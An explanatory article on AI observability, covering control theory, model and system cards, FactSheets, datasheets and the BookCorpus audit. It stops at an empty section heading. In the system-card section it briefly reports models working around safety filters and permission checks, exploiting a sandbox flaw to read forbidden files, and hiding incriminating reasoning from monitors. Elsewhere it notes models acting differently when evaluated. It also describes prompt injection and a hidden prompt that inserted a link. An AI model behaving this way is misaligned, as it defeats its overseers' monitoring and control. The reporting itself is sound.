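# Observability as a condition of AI release: model cards, datasheets and provenance logs

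## What observability means for an AI system

Observability is how well a given party can use the records and outputs it can see to work out the properties of a system that matter to that party. Software engineers borrowed the term from control engineering, and scholars who study the regulation of technology later adopted it too. In artificial intelligence (AI), observability matters most at release, when a company makes a model available to people who did not build it and who depend heavily on what the builder writes down. The main records are model cards and system cards, which describe a model and its tests; datasheets, which describe a dataset; and provenance logs, which track where a model, its data or its outputs came from. Whether the law should require such records before release is contested, and the debate is hard to follow without a clear idea of what the records would let anyone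 see.

### Models, parties and release routes

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, computes its answers from a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer's software adjusts these weights step by step until the model is good at predicting its training data, an enormous collection of text and other material. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller and more specific collection, and it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the model a set of tasks and scores its responses. Nobody can yet work out how a model behaves by reading its weights the way a programmer reads source code, except in fragments, so outsiders rely on evaluations and documents.

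A developer is an organisation that trains a model or substantially modifies it. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work, such as a bank that builds a loan assistant on another company's model. Users are the people who enter questions into the system or are affected by its results. Regulators enforce the law, and outside evaluators, such as academic groups and testing firms, examine models they did not build. These roles can overlap. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer, and a bank that fine-tunes a model heavily enough becomes the developer of the altered version.

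How much each party can see depends largely on the release route. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (through an interface that other programs call), downloadable, and fully open. Under hosted or API access, the model stays on machines the developer controls, and outsiders see little beyond its answers. The developer can then enforce its rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this arrangement under its usual name, structured access.

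Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, probe it and alter it, but the developer can no longer see what they do with it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

### The idea in control theory

Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in 1960 because engineers can rarely measure everything inside a machine and need to know what they can work out from the measurements they have. In Kalman's usage, the state of a system is the smallest set of numbers one must specify now to predict its later behaviour. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines a quantity that depends linearly on the state as observable if measurements of the output over a finite time are enough to determine its exact value.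 The system is completely observable if every such quantity is observable. The engineering society IEEE gives a plainer definition, which is that every distinct starting state produces a distinguishable output.

Two cooling tanks make a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures, in degrees above the temperature of the room. At each time step the first tank keeps half of its excess heat and the second keeps nine-tenths:

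x(k+1) = A x(k), with A = diag(0.5, 0.9)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here y is the sensor reading and C describes what the sensor measures. The observability matrix has C as its first row and CA as its second, and its rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A system with two variables is observable only if this rank is 2.

Suppose the sensor is on the first tank only, so that C = [1 0]. Then CA = [0.5 0], which is half of C, so the observability matrix has rank 1. If the tanks start at 4 and 10 degrees, the readings are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The readings are the same if the tanks start at 4 and 1,000 degrees, so the engineer can't determine the second tank's temperature from them, however long the readings continue.

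If the sensor instead reads the sum of the two temperatures, then C = [1 1] and CA = [0.5 0.9]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. Starting from 4 and 10 degrees, the first two readings are 14 and 11. The engineer solves x₁ + x₂ = 14 and 0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ = 11 and gets the only solution, 4 and 10. Both set-ups use one sensor that gives one number per step, but two readings of the sum reveal more than a thousand readings of the first tank, because what the sensor measures matters more than how many readings it takes.

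Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gave the general rule behind the example. When A is diagonal and its diagonal entries all differ, a column of zeros in the output matrix marks a variable that never shows in the output. The entries have to differ because if both tanks kept nine-tenths of their heat, the sum sensor would give the rows [1 1] and [0.9 0.9], the rank would fall to 1, and the engineer could observe the total but never learn how it divides between the tanks. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a system is observable without naming the quantity.

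Gilbert also warned of "hidden instabilities". If we put the sensor back on the first tank and change 0.9 to 1.1, the second tank heats up by 10% at every step while the readings fall towards zero.

### Where the analogy with language models fails

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to language models. It defined the state as the text the model is currently processing, and proved that an observer who sees all of that text can recover the state, which is close to trivial because the state is the text. The result changes when the provider adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's words that the provider need not show to the user. Liu and colleagues ran two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token (a word or piece of a word), and followed the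 output for up to 100 tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text was about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

Optimising the user's prompt to tell hidden prompts apart shrank the largest indistinguishable group on GPT-2 to about 1% of the possibilities, though that still left more than one. Another hidden prompt, built for the same study, made LLaMA-2-7B begin its answer to a question about the dangers of language models in the usual harmless words and then send the reader to a web link. The user had no way of noticing until the link appeared, but the provider, who wrote the prompt, knew all along. The same system was therefore observable by the provider but not by the user.

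The rank test works for linear systems. Its extension to non-linear systems assumes a smoothness that, as Liu and colleagues point out, language models lack, and for discrete states the remaining method is a search through combinations. The engineer with the tanks also knows A and C in advance, whereas an outsider testing a closed model knows neither. The outsider's problem is closer to the one Kalman (1963) addressed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, which is how much of an unknown system one can identify from its inputs and outputs. Kalman showed that, for linear systems, they determine only the part that is both controllable (inputs can steer it) and observable (outputs reveal it). Something similar holds informally for a model under test, since the results can't reveal a behaviour that no tester's prompt triggers.

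People want to know how a model behaves across thousands of conversations, not what its text window contains at step k. A hospital, for example, cares whether the model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. Measuring a model may also change its behaviour, whereas a tank does not react to the thermometer. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each.

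### Logs, metrics and traces

Software engineers use the word more loosely. OpenTelemetry is a widely used set of tools for instrumenting programs, and its introductory *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions nobody foresaw, without knowing its inner workings. Programs make this possible by emitting three kinds of signal. A log is a timestamped message about an event. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A trace follows a single request from one service to the next. By the primer's standard, a program is well instrumented if developers can investigate a fault without first having to add new signals.

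OpenTelemetry's example of an online shop has the same problem as the two tanks. The shop runs 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. An uptime metric, however detailed, does not show this fault.

SE-ML's *Build an ML Observability Infrastructure* recommends that logs share common identifiers for the request, the model version and the batch of data, so that an investigator can follow a bad answer back to the model and training data behind it. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), commercial tools for language models record traces, evaluation results, response times and the amount of text processed, and sometimes the inputs and outputs. These records normally go to the company that runs the software, and regulators and users see them only if someone shares them.

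### Observable by whom, and of what

Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, brought the term into the debate on regulating online platforms because they thought calls for transparency left out the practical work. They argued that disclosure produces knowledge only if someone can collect the evidence, keep collecting it as the system changes, and make sense of it. They also asked who can or should be in a position to judge. In one of their examples, German petrol stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which makes them available on the web and through independent apps. Here the driver is the party observing, the price is the property observed, and the record arrives in a form the driver can use. *Outside the Black Box* later applied the same approach to the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

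Whether an AI model is observable depends on who is observing it and what they want to find out. The developer can find out whether a certain novel was in the training data, but the novelist usually cannot. A clinic that tests a model on its own Spanish-speaking patients' questions may know its error rate there better than the developer does. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) applies a related idea to organisations. It measures how far a system can be known and corrected from the particular boundary within which an organisation governs, and it treats the system in use, rather than the model alone, as the thing to govern.

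The difference between a model and the system in use matters in practice. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the company attributed the problems to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, each affecting a different share of traffic on a different schedule. A document about the model alone could have left out all three.

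*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a party may fail to observe a property of an AI system. The first is that an operator conceals it, which a law can remedy by compelling disclosure or granting access. The second is that nobody has a method for establishing it. For instance, evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. Compelling a developer to publish its test results does not solve the second problem, because the developer does not have the answer either.

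### How it differs from transparency, interpretability, monitoring and auditability

Transparency means disclosing information, but that information may not reveal the property someone cares about. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, whose code, weights, training data and documentation are all public, from downloadable ones, whose developers publish only some components. A developer that posts the weights but keeps the training data private has disclosed a great deal, yet a researcher has no direct way to check whether the model saw a test's questions during training. Outsiders can also observe a system without its developer disclosing anything. Rieder and Hofmann report that before the 2017 German election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that collected what Google displayed when they searched for parties and candidates.

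Interpretability concerns why a model's internal computation leads to a given answer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in models of the standard design, different prompts almost always lead to different internal states, so the state identifies the prompt. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is computing the prompt efficiently. Recovering the whole prompt would make the input observable, but it would not explain why the model answered as it did.

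A company can monitor a system, watching chosen signals over time, and still not see what is wrong with it. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic learned of the fault from its customers, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts that the first complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open (quoted in Willison, 2025).

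Auditability is narrower still, and means that an examiner can check a particular claim against the evidence behind it. In another of Rieder and Hofmann's examples, David Kriesel used the German railway's public timetable interface to analyse delays and challenge the official punctuality figures. The delays were observable from outside, but timetable data could not show how the railway had calculated its own figures. Conversely, a developer could make a system auditable but not observable to users by keeping complete logs, opening them to one inspector under a confidentiality agreement and telling users nothing.

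### Three questions for every record

A model card, datasheet or provenance log makes something observable only if someone makes it, people use it, and it is accurate. A gauge on a machine can fail in the same three ways, because nobody installed it, nobody looks at it, or it gives the wrong reading.

The questions call for different evidence. Counting published documents answers the first. The second requires studying how deployers choose a model, since a datasheet can't affect their decisions if they don't read it. The third requires testing the model in the form people actually use. Its answer can change after publication, since a card that was accurate in March may be wrong by May if the developer has updated the model but not the card.

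## What model cards and system cards record

Model cards began as one- or two-page records for fairly simple models, such as programs that sort photographs or flag abusive comments. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them because people kept discovering the faults of commercial AI products only after the products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A buyer would have learned very little about these errors from the products' documentation, if there was any.

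### The nine sections

The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections. They intended it for many readers, including policymakers and people affected by a model, but it is most directly useful to an organisation deciding whether to adopt the model.

| Section | What the developer writes | What a deployer can decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, where to send questions | Whether this is the version on offer, and whether known bugs apply to it |
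| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Whether to consider the model at all |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that could change performance, and which of these the developer tested | Whether the tests covered the deployer's own conditions |
| Metrics | The measures of error, any decision threshold, and the method for estimating uncertainty | Whether the developer counted the mistakes that would be costly here |
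| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing | Whether the test cases resemble the deployer's cases |
| Training data | The same details where possible, and otherwise at least the mix of groups | Which biases to look for |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | How often the model is likely to fail on the deployer's own users |
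| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to health or safety, mitigations, especially fraught uses | Whether the use needs extra safeguards or an outside review |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice | Which tests to run before launch |

Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry on out-of-scope uses. A developer might write there that a text model is unsuitable for passages shorter than 100 tokens. Under metrics, the developer has to choose which errors to report, and people will disagree about the choice. The operator of a surveillance system may care most about the people it fails to detect, while the people under surveillance care more about false detections. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

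Of the nine sections in a model card, the one on training data has the least strict requirements. Developers should include public datasets in the test data so that others can run further tests, but if they regard the training data as proprietary, they need only give basic details, such as how groups are distributed in it.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They suggest using it for fun or to describe pictures to blind people, and they rule out using it to judge emotions because the annotators labelled how faces looked, not what people felt. They list gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant factors, but report results only for gender and age because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. The results therefore omit skin type, which mattered so much in Buolamwini's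 work, but deployers can learn of the omission from the card.

Another sample card covers a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that a developer must update the card with every release.

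"Model Cards for Model Reporting", which proposed the format, says that a card's quality depends on the integrity of the people who write it. It says the format is unlikely to be standardised soon to the degree needed to prevent misleading cards, so it also calls for outside audits and adversarial testing. The card was meant to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks, so the release decision would come before the card.

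### Disaggregated evaluation

The technical core of the proposal is disaggregated evaluation, in which the developer reports error rates for each group separately and not only for everyone together. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 people. The model makes mistakes on 3% of the 9,000 people in the majority group, which is 270 mistakes, and on 21% of the 1,000 people in a minority group, which is 210. The overall error rate is

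(270 + 210) / 10,000 = 4.8%

and a deployer who sees only this figure can't tell that the model fails one group seven times as often as the other. In general the overall rate is a weighted average,

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the two groups and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the test set. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, an overall rate of 4.8% also fits a model that errs on 4.8% of each group, and a model that never errs on the majority and errs on 48% of the minority. It is the same difficulty as with the cooling tanks, where a single reading of the sum did not reveal how the heat was divided. A second test on a different mix of people would supply the missing equation, but it is much simpler for the developer to publish both rates.

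A deployer can also use both rates to estimate the error rate for its own users. If its patients resemble the people in the test, a clinic where half the patients belong to the minority group should expect an error rate of about 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 21% = 12%, two and a half times the published average.

Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time can still hide a problem. Mitchell and colleagues take their example from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Emma DeGraffenreid was part of a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so the company could look fair to women and to Black people while hiring no Black women for either job.

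Error rates reported separately by sex and by age can also hide differences between groups defined by both. Imagine a classifier that errs on 2% of younger men and older women and on 20% of older men and younger women, with equal numbers in all four groups. The error rate is then 11% for men, women, younger people and older people alike, so a card with only those four figures would show no disparity. The effect is milder in the smile detector's results, where older men have a much higher false discovery rate than other groups. This means that when the program reports a smile on an older man's face, it is wrong unusually often.

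Groups soon become small when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 combinations, so a test on 1,200 people leaves 20 in each if they are evenly spread. If the model makes 4 mistakes in one group of 20, the measured error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests) runs from about 8% to 42%. For the 210 mistakes among 1,000 people, the interval runs only from about 19% to 24%. Under the proposal, model cards should therefore give confidence intervals next to the results. Without them, a deployer could accept or reject a model because of a chance result in a group of 20.

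Developers can recruit more people from small groups or generate artificial test cases. For the toxicity card, testers generated sentences by inserting different identity words into templates. According to the card, these sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people have given themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. For the smile detector, annotators judged gender and age from the photographs.

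### FactSheets

Two months before the model card proposal, IBM researchers posted a similar idea in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018). They based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's written assurance that a product meets a specified standard. The supplier runs the tests itself, and the declaration is often voluntary. Certification is stricter because an outside laboratory does the testing, as US rules require for children's products.

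A FactSheet describes a service, not a model. A speech translation service, for example, may use one model to transcribe speech, another to translate the text and a third to produce the new voice. The customer sends in a recording and gets one back in another language, without dealing with any of the models directly. Arnold and colleagues add that a system made of safe components may be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components, so documents on the components can't replace a test of the whole system.

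In a FactSheet, the supplier of an AI service answers questions about its purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. Some of these questions overlap with a model card, but others go further, such as whether the supplier has tested the service against deliberate attacks, how it expects the service to perform on data unlike the training data, and when it last updated the models. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared three documentation frameworks and found that only FactSheets covered how a supplier keeps a model accurate over time. A supplier may add new test results to a FactSheet but may not delete old ones, and any change to the service requires a new version of the sheet. Someone investigating a bad decision from last March could therefore look up the version that applied then.

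The comparison with declarations of conformity is limited because a supplier needs a standard to conform to. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to measure performance. They wanted precise common tests because suppliers choosing their own could pick flattering ones. Until such tests exist, a FactSheet is closer to a questionnaire that a supplier fills in about itself.

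### The card on Hugging Face

Most readers who come across a model card today will probably do so on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card is a text file called README.md that sits next to the model's other files. It opens with a header in YAML, a simple notation for labelled values. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the header for camembert-base, a French language model:

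```
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
---
```

Software can read the header of a Hugging Face model card, so visitors to the site can search for models by language, licence, task or training dataset. Hugging Face recommends that developers use the prose below the header to describe the model's intended uses and limitations, much as Mitchell and colleagues proposed, along with the training settings, data and test results.

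Hugging Face does not require a model card when someone publishes a model, and developers who write one may leave out any part of it. Many programming libraries add metadata to the card's header when a developer uploads a model, and the site can infer the task of some models from their configuration files. A tidy header is therefore weak evidence that anybody thought hard about the card. The sections on limitations and unsuitable uses, which would help a cautious deployer most, are in prose that only the developer can write.

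Two features of the header go beyond the 2018 proposal. The first lets a developer record a test score with a link to its source. In Hugging Face's example, the model Yi-34B scores 64.59 on a reasoning test, and the link leads to a public leaderboard where a reader can compare the number. The second is a field called base_model, where the developer names the model or models the new one was made from. The site then labels the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the original weights), a quantised version (the same weights stored less precisely to save memory) or a merge of several models.

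### System cards in 2026

The laboratories that train the most capable models publish far longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two models share one set of weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use, with safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is offered to vetted customers.

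The section lengths in the table of contents roughly reflect the company's priorities. Capability tests, which measure how well the model programs, does mathematics or answers medical questions, take up 40 pages. The assessment of catastrophic risks takes up 31 and cybersecurity 14. Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, takes up 49, and the model's own possible welfare 27. The description of the training data and training process takes up less than one page. Results by group, which were central to the original model card, have also shrunk, to three pages on a standard test of social bias and about two on performance in different languages.

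Dangerous-capability tests ask whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On that basis, the company released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. None of the nine model card sections proposed in 2018 records how a test result leads to a judgement and then to a safeguard, and this is the part of a system card that bears most directly on release.

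The alignment pages include results that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of cases. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The company ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside evaluators also contributed to its risk judgements and launch decision. One of them, METR, which tests frontier models, reported findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

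OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later as a web page. The card runs to 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' online index *Model Cards*, and opens with a seven-point safety overview. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting the stored versions of the model, monitoring its use of tools and adding an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The release decision therefore began inside the company, well before any customer was involved. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to put incriminating information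 there, so people who monitor the reasoning may miss more.

Google DeepMind publishes both model cards and separate safety reports. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) offers "essential information", and the index page, *Model cards*, calls the cards simple, structured overviews. The safety reports give the full results of dangerous-capability tests, which the cards summarise. The report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, includes reasoning that the model's card leaves out. It describes how the company imagined scenarios in which the model might help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and says that the company's estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

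These differences make it hard to compare laboratories. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged some 30,700 words, or around two hours of reading each. Some contained dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Campsie and colleagues point out that even when two companies report the same test, they may have given their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason.

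Comparing one laboratory's cards over time is easier than comparing cards from different laboratories. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) outlines Anthropic's November card and lists METR's findings in section 2.3.6, where the September card has its external tests of autonomy. A reader can put the two sections side by side and look for changes, which is not possible with a card from Anthropic and one from Google.

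Companies also revise these documents. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has six entries from September alone, and one of them corrects health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections two days after publication, including to several charts labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". A change log is a good sign because it shows readers what an earlier version got wrong, but anyone who saved the file on launch day has a different document from the one now online.

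### Which object a card describes

The mix-up over the charts is a small example of a larger problem. The 2018 proposal assumed there was one model to describe, with one set of results. Anthropic's September card covers two products with identical weights, and Free Systems made a separate trading card for each from the same material. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also presents the November release as a single underlying model with two names.

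Anthropic deals with this by stating in each section which of the two it tested, but some doubt remains. The summary of the September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in certain fields. The methods section describes it as having no safeguards, which would make it a good measure of what the underlying model can do. If both descriptions are right, the version tested is not quite the same as the one vetted customers receive.

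OpenAI's figures also describe more than one configuration. The company tested harmful requests on the model without the product's filters and other protections, because it wanted the model itself to be safe. For users under 18, it ran the tests with the protections for those users in place. Both choices are reasonable, but a deployer can't apply the two sets of figures to its own product in the same way. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a business that uses the same weights with its own system prompt may not get that improvement.

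Tools also change the system that a card has to describe. With the right tools, a model that could otherwise only write text can delete a file or send a payment. It may also read a web page or an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic tested prompt injection separately for programming, operating a computer and browsing the web, because the same weights face different attacks in each. When OpenAI launched "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, it described them in an appendix to the Astra card. But no laboratory can write an appendix for every combination of model and tools. If a firm connects Astra to its payroll system, only that firm is in a position to test the combined system.

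It can be unclear how much a fine-tuned model's card should include about the models it was derived from. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Interactive Model Cards* when they chose a small program that labels sentences as positive or negative. It was "technically three models": a general language model, a compressed copy of that model, and a version of the copy trained further for the task. They were unsure how much to include about the first two, and eventually combined the text of two existing cards. Google DeepMind (2026) took another approach in July with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots derived from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The card names the parent model and mentions additional training data, but readers have to consult the parent's card for the architecture and data processing.

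This saves repetition, but it depends on the parent's card not changing, and Google reserves the right to update its cards. The unalterable versions in the FactSheets proposal would solve that problem, but they would not show whether the parent's test results still hold after fine-tuning. Hugging Face advises developers who publish a quantised version of a model to document how its performance differs from the original's, even though the quantised version has had no new training.

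The hardest case is a product that passes requests to more than one model. According to Anthropic's change log, the revised safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that concerns the development of advanced language models triggers a fallback to an Opus model, which belongs to a different line with its own cards. A user who has chosen Fable may then be reading an answer from Opus. Suppose a product sends 80% of its requests to a model with a 2% error rate and 20% to a cheaper one with a 10% error rate. The product's error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the company changes the split to half and half, and each model's error rate stays the same, the product's error rate rises to 6%. Both models' cards would still be correct, but neither would show that the product had got worse.

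A card is best read as a description of one configuration, meaning particular weights with particular instructions, tools and safeguards on a particular date. Each result holds for the configuration the developer tested, and becomes a less reliable guide the further a deployer's set-up departs from it. For products made of several models, Arnold and colleagues sensibly proposed that the supplier of the whole product collect the sheets for the parts and add tests of the combination. A bank that builds a loan assistant on somebody else's model would be responsible for both tasks, as the supplier of the assistant.

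## What datasheets and other training-data records contain

System cards now run to hundreds of pages, but very few of those pages are about training data. A datasheet documents that data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where even a cheap capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Biased or mislabelled data can cause problems in every model trained on it, much as a faulty capacitor can disrupt a whole circuit.

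### Seven groups of questions

The datasheet has about fifty questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life. One question from each group gives an idea of what the datasheet covers.

| Group | A typical question | The harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, on whose behalf and with whose money? | A sponsor's interests shape the data without users knowing |
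| Composition | Which groups of people does it cover, and in what proportions? | A model fails people who barely appear in the data |
| Collection | Did the people in the data consent, and can they change their minds? | People's words or faces train systems they never agreed to |
| Processing | Did the creators keep the raw data? | A later user can't undo a step that makes the data unfit for a new task, such as reducing sentences to word counts |
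| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use the dataset? | A model trained on unsuitable data treats people unfairly |
| Distribution | Has a third party restricted the use of the data? | Users break a licence they didn't know about |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of known errors, and how will users hear of changes? | New models inherit mistakes that the creators have already found |

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because thinking about the answers might change what they collect. For the same reason, they opposed automating datasheets, and they worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section. They therefore spread those questions across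 the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

A datasheet is an account of a dataset written by its creators. Gebru and colleagues did not intend it as proof of what the dataset contains. Cryptographic methods of checking such claims are a separate subject.

### Shorter and narrower records

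Several related documents appeared at about the same time. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language data, focus on the people behind the text, including the annotators' native language and social background. Those details matter when, for example, annotators have to judge whether a comment is rude. The dataset nutrition label summarizes the main facts in a panel like the one on a food packet. Google's data card, first released with the Open Images image dataset, is a lightweight datasheet.

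On Hugging Face, where developers share datasets as well as models, the equivalent is the dataset card. Its standard sections cover the dataset's description, structure and creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) checked a random sample of 321 cards from July 2022. It found some content in 68% of the entries under description, but in only 17% under creation and 9% under considerations. Only 18% of the cards identified who had produced the source data.

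*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar pattern. The sections on uses and motivation were the most complete, and those on collection and processing were the least. Dataset publishers usually want others to use their data, so they explain how to use it, but they often leave out where it came from.

### The case of BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built BookCorpus in 2014 to train a model that matched dialogue in films with passages in books. They downloaded free books from Smashwords, a website for self-published authors. Google later used the collection to train BERT, a language model used in its search engine, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models. The only documentation of its contents was a short paragraph and six summary statistics. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and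 Vincent, 2021) provided a datasheet seven years after the collection was built.

The collectors had reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Of these, 4,255 appeared once, 2,101 twice, 741 three times, 82 four times and 6 five times, so 3,853 of the 11,038 files, or 35%, were repeats. A model trained on the collection would therefore train on some novels up to five times as often as others, though nobody had chosen to give those novels extra weight. The collection also had 98 empty files, and 655 files were shorter than its own minimum of 20,000 words.

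Many of the books could be read for free but not freely copied. A notice forbidding redistribution for commercial or non-commercial purposes occurs 111 times, and another directing readers without their own copy to return to Smashwords for one occurs 788 times. Bandy and Vincent concluded that the dataset probably violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books, and they found no sign that anyone had asked the authors. One author, on learning of the dataset, said that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

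The selection was also lopsided, with little non-fiction. Romance made up 26% of the files, a larger share than in the Smashwords catalogue as a whole or in a later replica of the dataset, and 600 files were in a category for vampires. Someone who knew only that a model had learned from thousands of books would probably not have expected this mix.

The original collectors could have written a better datasheet than Bandy and Vincent did, with much less work. The collectors had taken the dataset offline by 2021, and Bandy and Vincent obtained it only because of a security hole in the project's website. Bandy and Vincent couldn't fully explain why the individual book files held 173 million fewer words than the combined text. They also had to estimate the number of authors from a new survey of Smashwords, whereas the collectors could have saved each author's name while downloading the books.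 Their estimate was about 3,490 because they multiplied by 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the correct result is about 3,210.

They could also have acted on what they wrote down by deleting the duplicates and leaving out books whose notices forbade copying. A datasheet written in 2021 came too late to change the data BERT was trained on, though new users could still learn about the problems from it.

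### The licence audit of 2023

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets, compared with the one that Bandy and Vincent examined. Lawyers and machine learning researchers traced each dataset back to its source and creators, recorded the licence conditions, and compared them with the information on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. As a result, a company might download a dataset marked as free for commercial use when its creators had allowed only research.

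The audit dealt mostly with curated collections for fine-tuning, which have identifiable creators who can set a licence. Permission is harder to establish for the wider web. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), from the same initiative, examined the instructions that website owners leave, usually in a file called robots.txt, for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Within a year, owners had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that many developers train on, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A developer's permission to copy a page can therefore depend on when the crawler visited.

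### Why the form strains at web scale

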